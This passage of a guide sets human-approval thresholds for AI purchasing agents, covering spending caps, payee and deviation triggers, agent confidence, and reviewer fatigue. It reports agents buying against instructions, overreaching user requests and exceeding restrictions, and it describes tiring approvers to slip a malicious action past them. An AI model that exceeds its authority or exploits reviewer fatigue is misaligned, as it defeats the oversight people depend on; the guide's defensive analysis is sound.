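The buyer agent also caps the amount that any single proposal can move within a campaign at 30% of the total budget, according to Rijo, who cites the code as of October 2026. That is $15,000 on a $50,000 campaign, or three times the allowance in AdCP's example, and $1.5 million on a $5 million campaign. A percentage needs no adjustment for each campaign, but the amount at risk grows with the budget, so a large campaign also needs a dollar limit. And because the cap applies to each proposal separately, two successive proposals could move up to 60% of the budget.

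The wider set of protocols that includes this agent also has value limits. The Desk (2026) reports that in the protocols' July 2026 release, a person must approve spending outside set limits, and conventional, deterministic software controls every step that commits money.

Little is known yet about how these designs perform. In September 2026, the chief technology officer of the advertising technology company Adform said that neither AdCP nor IAB Tech Lab's protocols ran at scale (Rijo, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*, 2026).

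### Where to enforce the limit

A spending cap in the platform that makes the purchase controls what an agent can spend, while telling the agent to stay within its budget is only a request, as Brinsa (2026) argues in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*. A company can set the cap in its own software, at its card issuer or bank, or in a signed payment mandate, a tamper-evident record of what the agent may buy.

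| Where the limit is | What it can check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own software | Amounts, orders, invoices, suppliers and running totals | Payments from an account that the software doesn't control |
| The card issuer or bank | The amount, the payee and the total spent from that account | A wrong purchase of a normal size |
| A signed payment mandate | The limits the user approved, such as price, product and time | A wrong reading of what the user wanted; sellers that don't check mandates |

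The company's software has the most information, so detailed rules belong there. A bank or card limit is cruder, but it makes a good hard ceiling because it still works if the software fails or an attacker gets around it. One simple version is a separate account for the agent, with no overdraft, that the company tops up once a week. The agent can't spend more than the balance, and the company has a running total without writing any software.

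Mandates address a gap in the information that passes from AI providers to retailers. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The user may have given the agent access to a shopping account weeks earlier, so the retailer sees a valid digital token and completes the sale. The retailer doesn't receive the instruction not to buy, because it never leaves the AI provider's system.

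The article proposes sending the limits with the task. The provider would turn the request into terms that other systems can enforce, such as a 15-minute limit on searching, a ban on purchases, and a ban on passing purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these terms and the provider would sign them. The retailer and the payment service could then verify who issued the terms and whether anyone had altered them, and check the terms before each action.

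Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographically signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. But Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, points out that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. A mandate therefore works well as a limit when its terms are precise, and otherwise serves mainly as evidence in a dispute.

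### Purchases within the limit but outside the agent's authority

A value limit restricts how much an agent may spend, but not what it spends the money on. In an example from PYMNTS, a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, but the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another. The purchase is well within the card's limit, but nobody approved that seller. The lower price makes the mistake harder to notice because any check on the amount will show a saving.

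Wagman describes a similar failure with a family vacation. The agent stays within its $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorized, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman adds that no rule yet establishes whether the user, the AI provider, the merchant or the payment company bears the loss. A business should therefore assume that it may have to bear the loss.

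OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, doesn't need a transaction limit for now because it asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, since an agent that always asks does little more than speed up checkout. The break-even formula supports that view more for businesses than for consumers. Holding all of the invented wholesaler's payments would cost $20,000 a week, but a consumer who approves a purchase by tapping a phone may lose only a few cents' worth of time. If holding a payment cost 10 cents and the other figures stayed the same, the limit would be $67.

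For a business, a better remedy is to record what each approval covers. When a manager at the invented wholesaler approves a $6,000 service renewal, the record should include the supplier, service and dates as well as the price. If the agent then tries to pay a different supplier $4,800, the software holds the payment because the payee doesn't match, even though the amount is below both the approved price and the $6,667 limit. Wagman's example condition, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", can work the same way if the seller labels its fares correctly.

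Other parts of a request are harder to turn into rules. A purchase order has no field that shows whether a hotel is close enough to the beach or a substitute part is good enough. A change of supplier is much easier to detect, and a company can also set a lower value limit for payees it has never paid.

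## Triggers for risky counterparties and unusual actions

A single value limit is too loose for new suppliers and too strict for regular ones. In an average week, the invented wholesaler makes 2,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong. Only 100 payments go to payees it has never paid before, but these include 4 of the wrong ones. The break-even formula, which gives the smallest payment worth holding, therefore produces a different limit for each group.

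| Invented wholesaler's payees | Payments a week | Wrong payments | Chance of error | One approver above | Second approver above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 4 | 4% | $833 | $1,667 |
| Known | 1,900 | 6 | 0.32% | about $10,560 | about $21,100 |
| All | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | $6,667 | $13,333 |

The single limit of $6,667 lets a $5,000 payment to a new payee go through without review, although a review would cost $10 and save $60 on average. It also sends an $8,000 payment to a known payee to an approver, although that review saves only about $7.60.

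A company needs several months of records to set these limits. If the invented wholesaler's 4 wrong payments had come from one week of records, the true error rate for new payees could plausibly be between 1% and 10%, and the right limit between about $340 and $3,000.

### Checking the counterparty

Several facts about a counterparty can justify a hold, including that it is a new payee. Each needs a different check, so the request should include which trigger fired.

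| Trigger | What may be wrong | What the approver should do |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to a payee | The supplier is fake, or the account isn't the supplier's | Find the approved order and confirm who owns the account |
| Recently changed bank details | A fraudster is posing as the supplier | Call a number already on file |
| Possible sanctions match | The payment may be illegal | Compare the payee's full details with the list entry |
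| Credit warning | The supplier may fail before it delivers | Pay on delivery, or reduce the deposit |
| Email domain or account name that differs from the record | Someone is imitating the supplier | Contact the supplier through the details on file |
| Unidentified agent on the other side | Nobody may be accountable for the sale | Find the company behind the agent and have it confirm the offer |

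For a first payment, the company can use an account validation service. Bennett (2025) explains in *Tips for Originators to Comply with the 2026 Risk Management Rules* that basic services confirm only that an account with that number is open, while fuller ones also identify the owner. The basic check catches typing errors but does little against fraud, because a fraudster's account is open too. A small test payment has the same weakness unless the real supplier confirms that it arrived.

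When a supplier's bank details change, the agent should hold both the change and the next payment for human approval. The second hold gives another chance to catch a forged request, but only if the second approver makes a new call, since relying on the first approver's note could repeat the same mistake. The trigger should stay active until the supplier, reached through the old contact details, confirms that a payment has arrived. If it expired after 30 days, a fraudster could wait until then. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, which includes this kind of fraud, at $3 billion.

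In the euro area, banks now do part of the name check. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. The possible results are match, close match, no match and verification not possible. For a close match, the payer also sees the name on the account.

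Software can let a payment continue on a match and hold it on the other three results, but it should take the name from the company's own supplier record. If the agent copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, they may match. A mismatch can be harmless. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* notes that customers sometimes know a business by its marketing name rather than its registered one, and advises them to ask the business about it. The company can then add the registered name to its record to prevent the same false alarm.

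Payments that an agent makes in batches may not go through this check. Deutsche Bank explains that corporate clients can opt out of it for bulk files, which contain many payments. A company that has opted out for speed should reconsider before it lets an agent prepare those files.

Sanctions screening also produces many near matches. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, recommends in *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* that a company research a possible match before contacting the office. If only one of two or more names matches, such as the surname, OFAC does not normally count it as a valid match. Otherwise, the approver compares the whole sanctions entry with the counterparty's details, including any address, nationality and date of birth, and gathers any details that are missing. Unless the match is exact or the company has other evidence that the counterparty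 is sanctioned, OFAC advises against blocking the transaction before discussing it with the office. Blocking means freezing the money, which is a bigger step than holding a payment while someone checks.

OFAC's sanctions search tool has a slider that sets how close a name must be to count as a possible match. OFAC doesn't recommend a setting, so the company has to choose its own balance between missed matches and false alarms. Since even a small payment to a sanctioned firm can be illegal, the agent should hold a payment of any size if the recipient is a possible match.

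A credit warning about a supplier matters most when the company pays in advance, and makes little difference to a payment for goods that have already arrived.

When another AI agent makes the offer or sends the invoice, the company should find out which business operates it. A digital signature can show who controls the agent, but not that the agent has authority to agree to the price. Until a person at that business confirms that it operates the agent and has given it that authority, the safest course is to apply the new-payee limit, even if the agent uses a familiar supplier's name.

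Nacha sets the rules for ACH, the network that carries ordinary transfers between US banks. Since June 2026, it has required every business that sends ACH payments to have procedures reasonably intended to identify payments that are unauthorized or that someone obtained by lying about their identity, their authority or who owns the account. Businesses must review these procedures at least once a year, but they don't have to screen every payment or screen payments before the money leaves. The daily report of payments to new payees and new accounts that Bennett recommends could be part of such a procedure, but an approval threshold can stop a payment before the money leaves.

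### Measuring how unusual an action is

Checks on the counterparty won't catch a mistaken payment to the right supplier, such as when an agent orders 400 boxes of paper instead of 40 from a firm the company has used for years. A deviation trigger holds an action that differs enough from what is usual. Setting one up involves choosing a comparison group, measuring the distance from it, and setting a cut-off.

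The comparison group should contain actions you would expect to resemble the new one. A $9,000 payment may be normal for the company but very unusual for a window cleaner who usually charges $300. Past orders of the same item from the same supplier make the best group, if there are enough of them. Otherwise, the software can widen the group to the same item from any supplier, and then to similar items.

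The simplest measure of distance is a percentile, the share of past values that are lower than the new one. A rule that holds everything above the 99th percentile is easy to explain and creates a predictable workload of about 1% of actions if nothing changes, or 20 of the invented wholesaler's 2,000 weekly payments. But it holds that 1% even in a week with no mistakes. It also needs at least a hundred or so past values, and it can't distinguish an order slightly above the previous record from one a hundred times larger.

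For short histories, the distance from the median works better. Suppose the invented wholesaler's last nine paper orders were for 36, 38, 39, 40, 40, 42, 43, 45 and 400 boxes, and the last of these was a mistake. The calculation is as follows:

1. Find the median, the middle value. Here it is 40.
2. Find how far each order is from 40. In ascending order, the distances are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 360.
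3. Take the median of those distances, which is 2. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
4. Divide the new order's distance from 40 by the MAD. An order of 60 boxes is 20 away, or 10 MADs.

With a cut-off of 5 median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median, the software would hold any order below 30 or above 50 boxes. The median and the MAD hardly change when one value is wildly wrong. The more familiar method uses the average and the standard deviation, which the one mistaken order for 400 boxes raises to 80 and 120. A second order for 400 boxes would then be only 2.7 standard deviations above average, so a common cut-off of three would let it through.

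If the company orders exactly 40 boxes almost every time, the MAD is zero and an order for 41 looks infinitely unusual. The software therefore needs to ignore differences smaller than a set minimum, such as 10% of the median.

The cut-off determines how many misses and false alarms the company gets, and no formula gives the right value for every measure. A company can start with a guess and test it on past payments before putting it into use. It can also set different cut-offs for high and low values. An unusually low price rarely loses the company as much money as an unusually high one, though it may be a sign of the wrong item.

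| Measure | What to compare it with | Mistake it can reveal | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The contract price | An overcharge, or a price for the wrong unit | An agreed increase that nobody recorded |
| Quantity | Past orders of the same item | An extra zero, or cases instead of single items | A large order from a new customer |
| Timing | The delivery date and the usual gap between invoices | A payment for goods that haven't arrived | A supplier that changed its billing date |
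| Frequency | The usual number of payments in a week | A duplicate invoice or a split purchase | Several part deliveries |

Price is the best trigger to start with because the contract gives the expected price and no purchase history is needed. The percentage threshold should have a dollar minimum. Otherwise, a 10% overcharge on a $20 order will use $10 in approver time and delay to question a $2 difference. The hour of day is a standard warning sign for human buyers, but it is much less useful for an agent that works all night.

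### New suppliers, seasons and drift

A new supplier has no past invoices for comparison, so the company can check its first ones against the order, the contract and invoices from similar suppliers. It can also apply the lower value limit for new payees until the supplier counts as known. If a few payments are enough to reach that status, a fraudster can send three small, plausible invoices and then a large one. A safer rule also requires several months without a dispute and limits the next payment to a modest multiple of the largest one that a person has checked.

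Seasonal changes cause the opposite problem, a burst of false alarms. If a wholesaler always triples its orders before Christmas, a comparison with October will flag nearly everything. Comparing with the same weeks of the previous year helps, but a company with one year of records has only one Christmas to compare with. The company can also measure each supplier's share of the week's total spending. If every supplier's orders triple, the shares stay the same, so a supplier stands out only if its orders grow much faster than the rest. This method would miss a mistake that triples every order, so the company still needs its limit on total spending.

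Slow drift is more dangerous because it triggers no alarms. Suppose a supplier raises its price by 2% every month. Each invoice is close to the one before, and a baseline that follows recent invoices rises with them. After a year, the company is paying 27% more. To catch this, the software should also compare each price with a reference that only a person can change, such as the contract price. It should leave refused and disputed payments out of the baseline so that mistakes don't gradually become normal.

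### Most flagged payments are correct

Most of the payments that even a good rule holds are correct. Suppose the invented wholesaler has a deviation rule that holds 7 of the 10 wrong payments each week and only 3% of the 1,990 correct ones, or about 60. Only about one in ten of the 67 or so payments held each week is then wrong.

The 3% applies to far more payments than the 70%, so the result is worse than people expect from the two rates. For the same reason, reducing false alarms improves the queue more than catching the remaining errors does.

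| Invented wholesaler's rule | Payments held a week | Share of held payments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 7 of 10 wrong and 3% of correct payments | 67 | 10% |
| Flags all 10 wrong payments instead of 7 | 70 | 14% |
| Flags 1.5% of correct payments instead of 3% | 37 | 19% |
| Flags 6% of correct payments instead of 3% | 126 | 6% |

About one in ten of the held payments is wrong, still far more than chance would give. Holding 67 payments costs about $670, and a careful approver catches half of the 7 wrong ones, so each catch costs about $190, compared with $4,000 when payments are held at random.

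The flag also changes the break-even limit. Flagged payments have about a 10.5% chance of an error, so reviewing them is worthwhile above about $320. For unflagged payments, the chance is 0.16% and the limit is about $21,500. If its error counts are reliable, the company could therefore let the smallest flagged payments through without review and stop reviewing many large, unflagged ones.

### Combining triggers

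A company that uses several triggers has to decide what to do when they give conflicting results. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends classifying each request by the kind of action and by facts about the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. It also recommends that fixed rules, not a language model, make the final classification. These recommendations leave open how the rules should combine the facts.

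The simplest method is to hold a payment if any one trigger fires. It is easy to understand, and no reassuring fact can cancel a warning. But false alarms add up. If the invented wholesaler had five unrelated triggers that each flagged 3% of correct payments, together they would flag about 14%, or 280 payments a week compared with 60 for a single trigger. The list of triggers also tends to grow, because adding one is easy to justify after an incident.

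A weighted scoring rule gives each warning sign points and holds the payment when the total passes a cut-off. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a risk score from 0 to 100 with one cut-off, and treats a missed dangerous action as far worse than a false alarm. A score can catch a payment with several mild warning signs, none of which would justify a hold alone. If the company has enough past errors to work out how often payments with each score were wrong, it can put that rate into the break-even formula to get a value limit for each score.

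Risk scores can go wrong in ways that are hard to see. A first payment involves a new payee, a new account and no history, so in a badly designed score one fact is counted three times. Points subtracted for ten years of good relations may also cancel out the points added for a changed bank account, even though a long relationship is what a fraudster posing as a supplier wants to exploit. And approvers can't tell what to check from a score of 73, as they could from a reason such as "bank account changed on Tuesday".

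A table of value against risk avoids most of these problems. For the invented wholesaler, it could look like this:

| Invented wholesaler's payment | Known payee, no warnings | New payee, no other warnings | Changed bank details or possible sanctions match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $833 | Pay | Pay | Hold |
| $833 to $10,560 | Pay | Hold | Hold |
| Above $10,560 | Hold | Hold | Hold |

For most companies, this table is the best method to start with. A manager can read it in a minute, an auditor can check it, and the software has to make only a few comparisons. The last column works like the any-one-trigger rule, but only for warnings so serious that the amount doesn't matter. The table is cruder than a score because it treats all payments in a cell alike. A company with several years of recorded errors could use a score to sort payments into the columns, as long as it keeps the serious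 warnings out of the score.

### The agent's own confidence as a trigger

A company could also ask the agent how sure it is about each payment and hold the ones it is unsure about. This takes almost no extra work, and it might catch mistakes that no one thought to write a rule for. It works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

Agents are usually too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three leading models, then had an agent built on the same model review each solution. The reviewers predicted success rates of 61% to 77%, but the true rates were 22% to 35%. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that when models estimated their chances of success before starting a task, their predictions were 13 to 41 percentage points too high.

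The trigger can work even if the agent is overconfident, as long as its confidence scores separate right results from wrong ones. If an agent reported 95% when it was right and 85% when it was wrong, the company could hold everything below 90%. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct result has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers scored only 0.51 to 0.58.

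*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a business threshold. It ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records and used each agent's stated confidence to decide which answers a clinician should review. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and had almost no relationship to the agents' accuracy. For example, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right almost equally often, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Some Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no cut-off could divide those cases.

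As a rough estimate, if the confidence scores of right and wrong payments form two bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.71 would flag about 790 correct payments in order to catch 7 of the invented wholesaler's 10 wrong ones. The deviation rule flags about 60 correct ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for confidence, from tests of five open-weight models on difficult research questions. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. At that level, the invented wholesaler would still hold about 345 correct payments to flag 7 wrong ones. Halfway through the task, no signal tested exceeded 0.60, apparently because agents often abandon one line of search for another. If a company uses confidence at all, it should therefore measure it when the agent proposes the payment, not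 while the agent is still choosing a supplier.

The gap between 0.85 and 0.51 probably reflects the tasks as well as the methods. An agent looking for an obscure fact can often check whether its answer fits every clue, but faulty code can look finished. An agent's confidence is likely to be least useful against fraud, where someone has worked to make the wrong payment look right, for example by forging an invoice. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested payments.

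More capable models may not be better at predicting their own failures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would complete, although Claude models improved. Training models to make these predictions is more promising. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent's confidence estimates on the actual outcomes of its tasks, and the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in simulated environments. To be trained this way, a purchasing agent would need a record of which payments turned out to be wrong.

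Facts about the work seem more useful than the agent's confidence for deciding when to ask a human. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. A rule that used confidence alone changed none of the five models' decisions. Rules that used only indicators from the workflow did at least as well as rules that also used confidence.

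Requiring the agent to check its work also helps. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had agents design mechanical parts from written specifications. When agents answered in one attempt, 14.1% of the results were parts that looked valid and that the agent called finished, but that failed at least one requirement. The figure fell to 3.2% when agents had to see measurements of the final part before they could call it finished. It was about 9% when agents were given the same measurements without that requirement. In purchasing, the equivalent is software that shows the agent the order, the delivery record and the invoice side by side, and rejects any payment request made before that comparison.

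An agent's doubt is still worth acting on. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft protocol and not an adopted standard, requires a hold whenever the agent asks for human judgment, even if the rules would allow the action. Other triggers, such as an exhausted budget, must cause a hold however confident the agent is. The system also logs each hold that a rule caused when the agent had expressed no doubt, and a pattern of these should prompt a review of that agent. For payments, the agent's confidence should work like a model judge's opinion, so low confidence can add a hold but high confidence should never release one.

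## How many requests people can review well

Every trigger sends its requests to the same few approvers. At the invented wholesaler, value limits hold 160 payments a week, the new-payee limit holds 90, and the deviation rule holds 67. Forty payments meet two of these conditions, so the total is 277, or about 55 each working day. The held payments include 8 of the week's 10 wrong ones, and approvers catch 4 of those 8.

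That result assumes approvers read the last request of the day as carefully as the first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. If approvers miss a larger share of mistakes as the queue grows, a company can catch fewer mistakes overall by holding more payments for review.

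### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated checker would replace most permission prompts, and it reported a test of how well people review those prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

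The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions.

Adding human review to the checker would also have made very little difference. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, so using both would have raised the number of refused commands from 937 to 943.

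These results call for caution, partly because Anthropic was assessing its own product in the announcement that made it the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and an employee who would have to explain a missing $50,000 might read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The 89% also leaves out false alarms, so a checker that blocked everything would score 100%.

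The 13.6% catch rate is a reason not to assume 50%, although it is not a good estimate for a finance team, because payments differ from programming commands too. At 13.6%, the invented wholesaler's approvers would catch about one wrong payment a week instead of four.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the checker contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

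This comparison is weaker than the test. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily when the checker was on, the checker would look safer than it was.

### What approval rates can show

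Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) give this some support. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off.

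However, you would also expect a high approval rate if most requests are fine. Of the invented wholesaler's 277 held payments, 269 are correct, so an approver who never made a mistake would approve 97% of them. The rate alone can't distinguish that approver from one who approves nearly everything unread.

The 39% figure is also ambiguous, since a programmer may reject a plan because they prefer another method, without having found a mistake. The figure suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands, but not that they are better at finding errors in plans.

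Changes in the same person's behavior over time are more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on the code fell by 22%, and the reviewers who became more lenient tended to be those who commented less. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code.

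The agents' code may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, so they can't rule this out. They think habituation is the better explanation because reviewers' effort fell along with their refusals.

Too many requests can also lead people to turn off approval requests altogether. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

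### When holding more catches less

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulated how overloading a reviewer could make a stricter threshold less safe. Turan labeled 125 actions by programming agents, most of them hard cases, and classed 83 as dangerous. Software gave each action a risk score and held those at or above a cut-off for review. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set capacity. Each request beyond that lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reached that minimum at the 65th request.

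| Simulated reviewer's capacity | Share of actions held at the safest setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through when everything is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Holding every action for review let more of the dangerous ones through, because reviewing the safe ones used up the reviewer's attention. A reviewer with twice the capacity did better and could handle more requests, but still did worse when asked about every action than when asked about fewer.

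Turan's simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue formula and measured agreement among three AI personas, which agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The simulation therefore shows what follows if people tire in this way, and its percentages shouldn't be used to set a real limit. Turan also excludes cases such as bank fraud, where a company eventually learns which decisions were wrong and can measure how often its reviewers are right. Businesses also eventually discover many wrong payments, so they can test their own approvers instead of assuming a fatigue formula.

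The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. Under a policy that held 88% of routine actions for review, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 approved a malicious action 40% of the time when it followed 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that held 26%, the attack only began to work after about 100 harmless actions. In purchasing, a fraudster could send dozens of slightly odd invoices to tire the approver before sending the fraudulent one.

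Turan's ideas come from older research on when a machine should hand a decision to a person. Chow's reject rule is based only on the machine's errors. Later methods, known as learning to defer, also estimate whether the person would be right.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) added a limit on each person's workload, because otherwise the best analyst would receive every case. The system estimated how likely each of nine simulated fraud analysts was to judge each alert correctly, then divided the alerts among the analysts and an automated model. This reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

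*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy declines after a short warm-up. Its system accounted for how much work the expert had already done and beat methods that assumed constant accuracy. But the experts were again simulated, so this research is more useful for deciding how to allocate an approver's attention than for predicting when it will run out.

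In the invented wholesaler example, a little reviewer fatigue is enough to cancel the benefit of holding more payments. Suppose the firm lowers its limits and holds 600 payments a week. Those 600 include 9 of the 10 wrong payments, but the catch rate falls to 25%.

| Invented wholesaler's week | 277 payments held | 600 payments held |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments held | 8 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 25% |
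| Wrong payments caught | 4 | About 2 |
| Wrong payments that go out | 6 | About 8 |
| Cost of holding | $2,770 | $6,000 |

The firm pays more than twice as much and catches about half as many mistakes. This would be a bad deal even if the catch rate fell by less than half. Approvers catch fewer than 4 of the 9 wrong payments in the queue if the rate is below about 44%.

### Setting a review budget

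A review budget is the number of requests that approvers can handle in a day or week before their catch rate falls seriously. The company sets this number first and then adjusts its thresholds to fit. No published figure gives the right budget for payments. The 50 prompts in Anthropic's test were short commands, whereas one bank-detail check can involve a phone call, so a company has to measure its own approvers.

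If there are more requests than the budget allows, the company should keep those that save the most. Holding a flagged $400 payment saves the invented wholesaler about $12.60 on average, and holding a $5,000 payment to a new payee saves $60. Both save more than the $10 cost of a hold, but if there is room for only one, the company should hold the $5,000 payment. When approvers are overloaded, each extra request also makes them worse at reviewing the others. The break-even formula leaves this out because it counts only the $10 cost of each hold.

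Some requests, such as changes to bank details, possible sanctions matches and decisions that the law reserves for a person, should stay in the queue no matter how little reviewing them saves. The company should never release payments just because the queue is full, since an attacker could then fill it on purpose. Instead, it can raise the limits for routine payments or add approvers. Two people sharing the invented wholesaler's queue would each have about 28 requests a day.

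The main drawback of a budget is that the company knowingly lets some wrong payments through without review. This can be hard to defend after a loss, even if the policy reduces losses overall. Adding reviewers avoids this problem but costs more. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone check long runs of approvals by the same person, which takes up some of the time the budget was meant to save.

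### Approving plans and groups of requests

A manager could approve a month's orders at once, specifying the suppliers, items, quantities and maximum prices. The software would then let matching payments through and hold the rest. This would replace many small decisions with one that deserves careful attention.

A person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. For example, someone who approves a plan to buy paper from a regular supplier won't see that the agent later enters the wrong account number. Plan approval can therefore replace a separate request to approve the purchase, but not the checks on the invoice, delivery and bank account.

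Grouping requests is less drastic. An approver might review all of a supplier's held invoices together, twice a day. They then look up the contract only once per batch, and they can see duplicates and split purchases that are easy to miss in separate requests.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence for grouping checks. In its experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. A model set the points at which to ask for confirmation by comparing the time each check took with the time needed to find an error and redo the work. People finished 13.5% faster with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. But the experiment didn't compare them with asking at every step, and the faster finish doesn't show that people caught more errors. Payments also have to be checked before the money leaves.

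Grouping delays payments until the next batch. It also tempts people to approve everything with one click, as the Citigroup trader did. The approver should decide on each unusual payment separately, and changes to bank details should never be grouped.

### Using an automated first check

An automated checker can shorten the queue by handling some requests before a person sees them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

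People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the 7 that went too far. In a second group, a model allowed 8 of the actions and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the 7 and spent an average of 120 seconds on the task instead of 142. The model's check saved work and seemed to reduce protection only slightly, but having fewer requests didn't make people more careful. Eighteen requests may have been too few to tire anyone.

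A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The reason is unclear, but asking people to write their own rules isn't a dependable way to reduce the number of requests they have to review.

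Anthropic's 89% is encouraging, but its planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many wrong payments are less obvious. In purchasing, the company should therefore first test the checker on real payments without letting it release any. The checker should then start by releasing the held payments where a review saves least, such as small flagged payments to known suppliers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

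### What a request should show

People can't review a request well if it leaves out the facts they need. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Similarly, a request that says only "Pay invoice 4471" leaves out the amount and who would be paid.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of request in a study where 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one example, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data.

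| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

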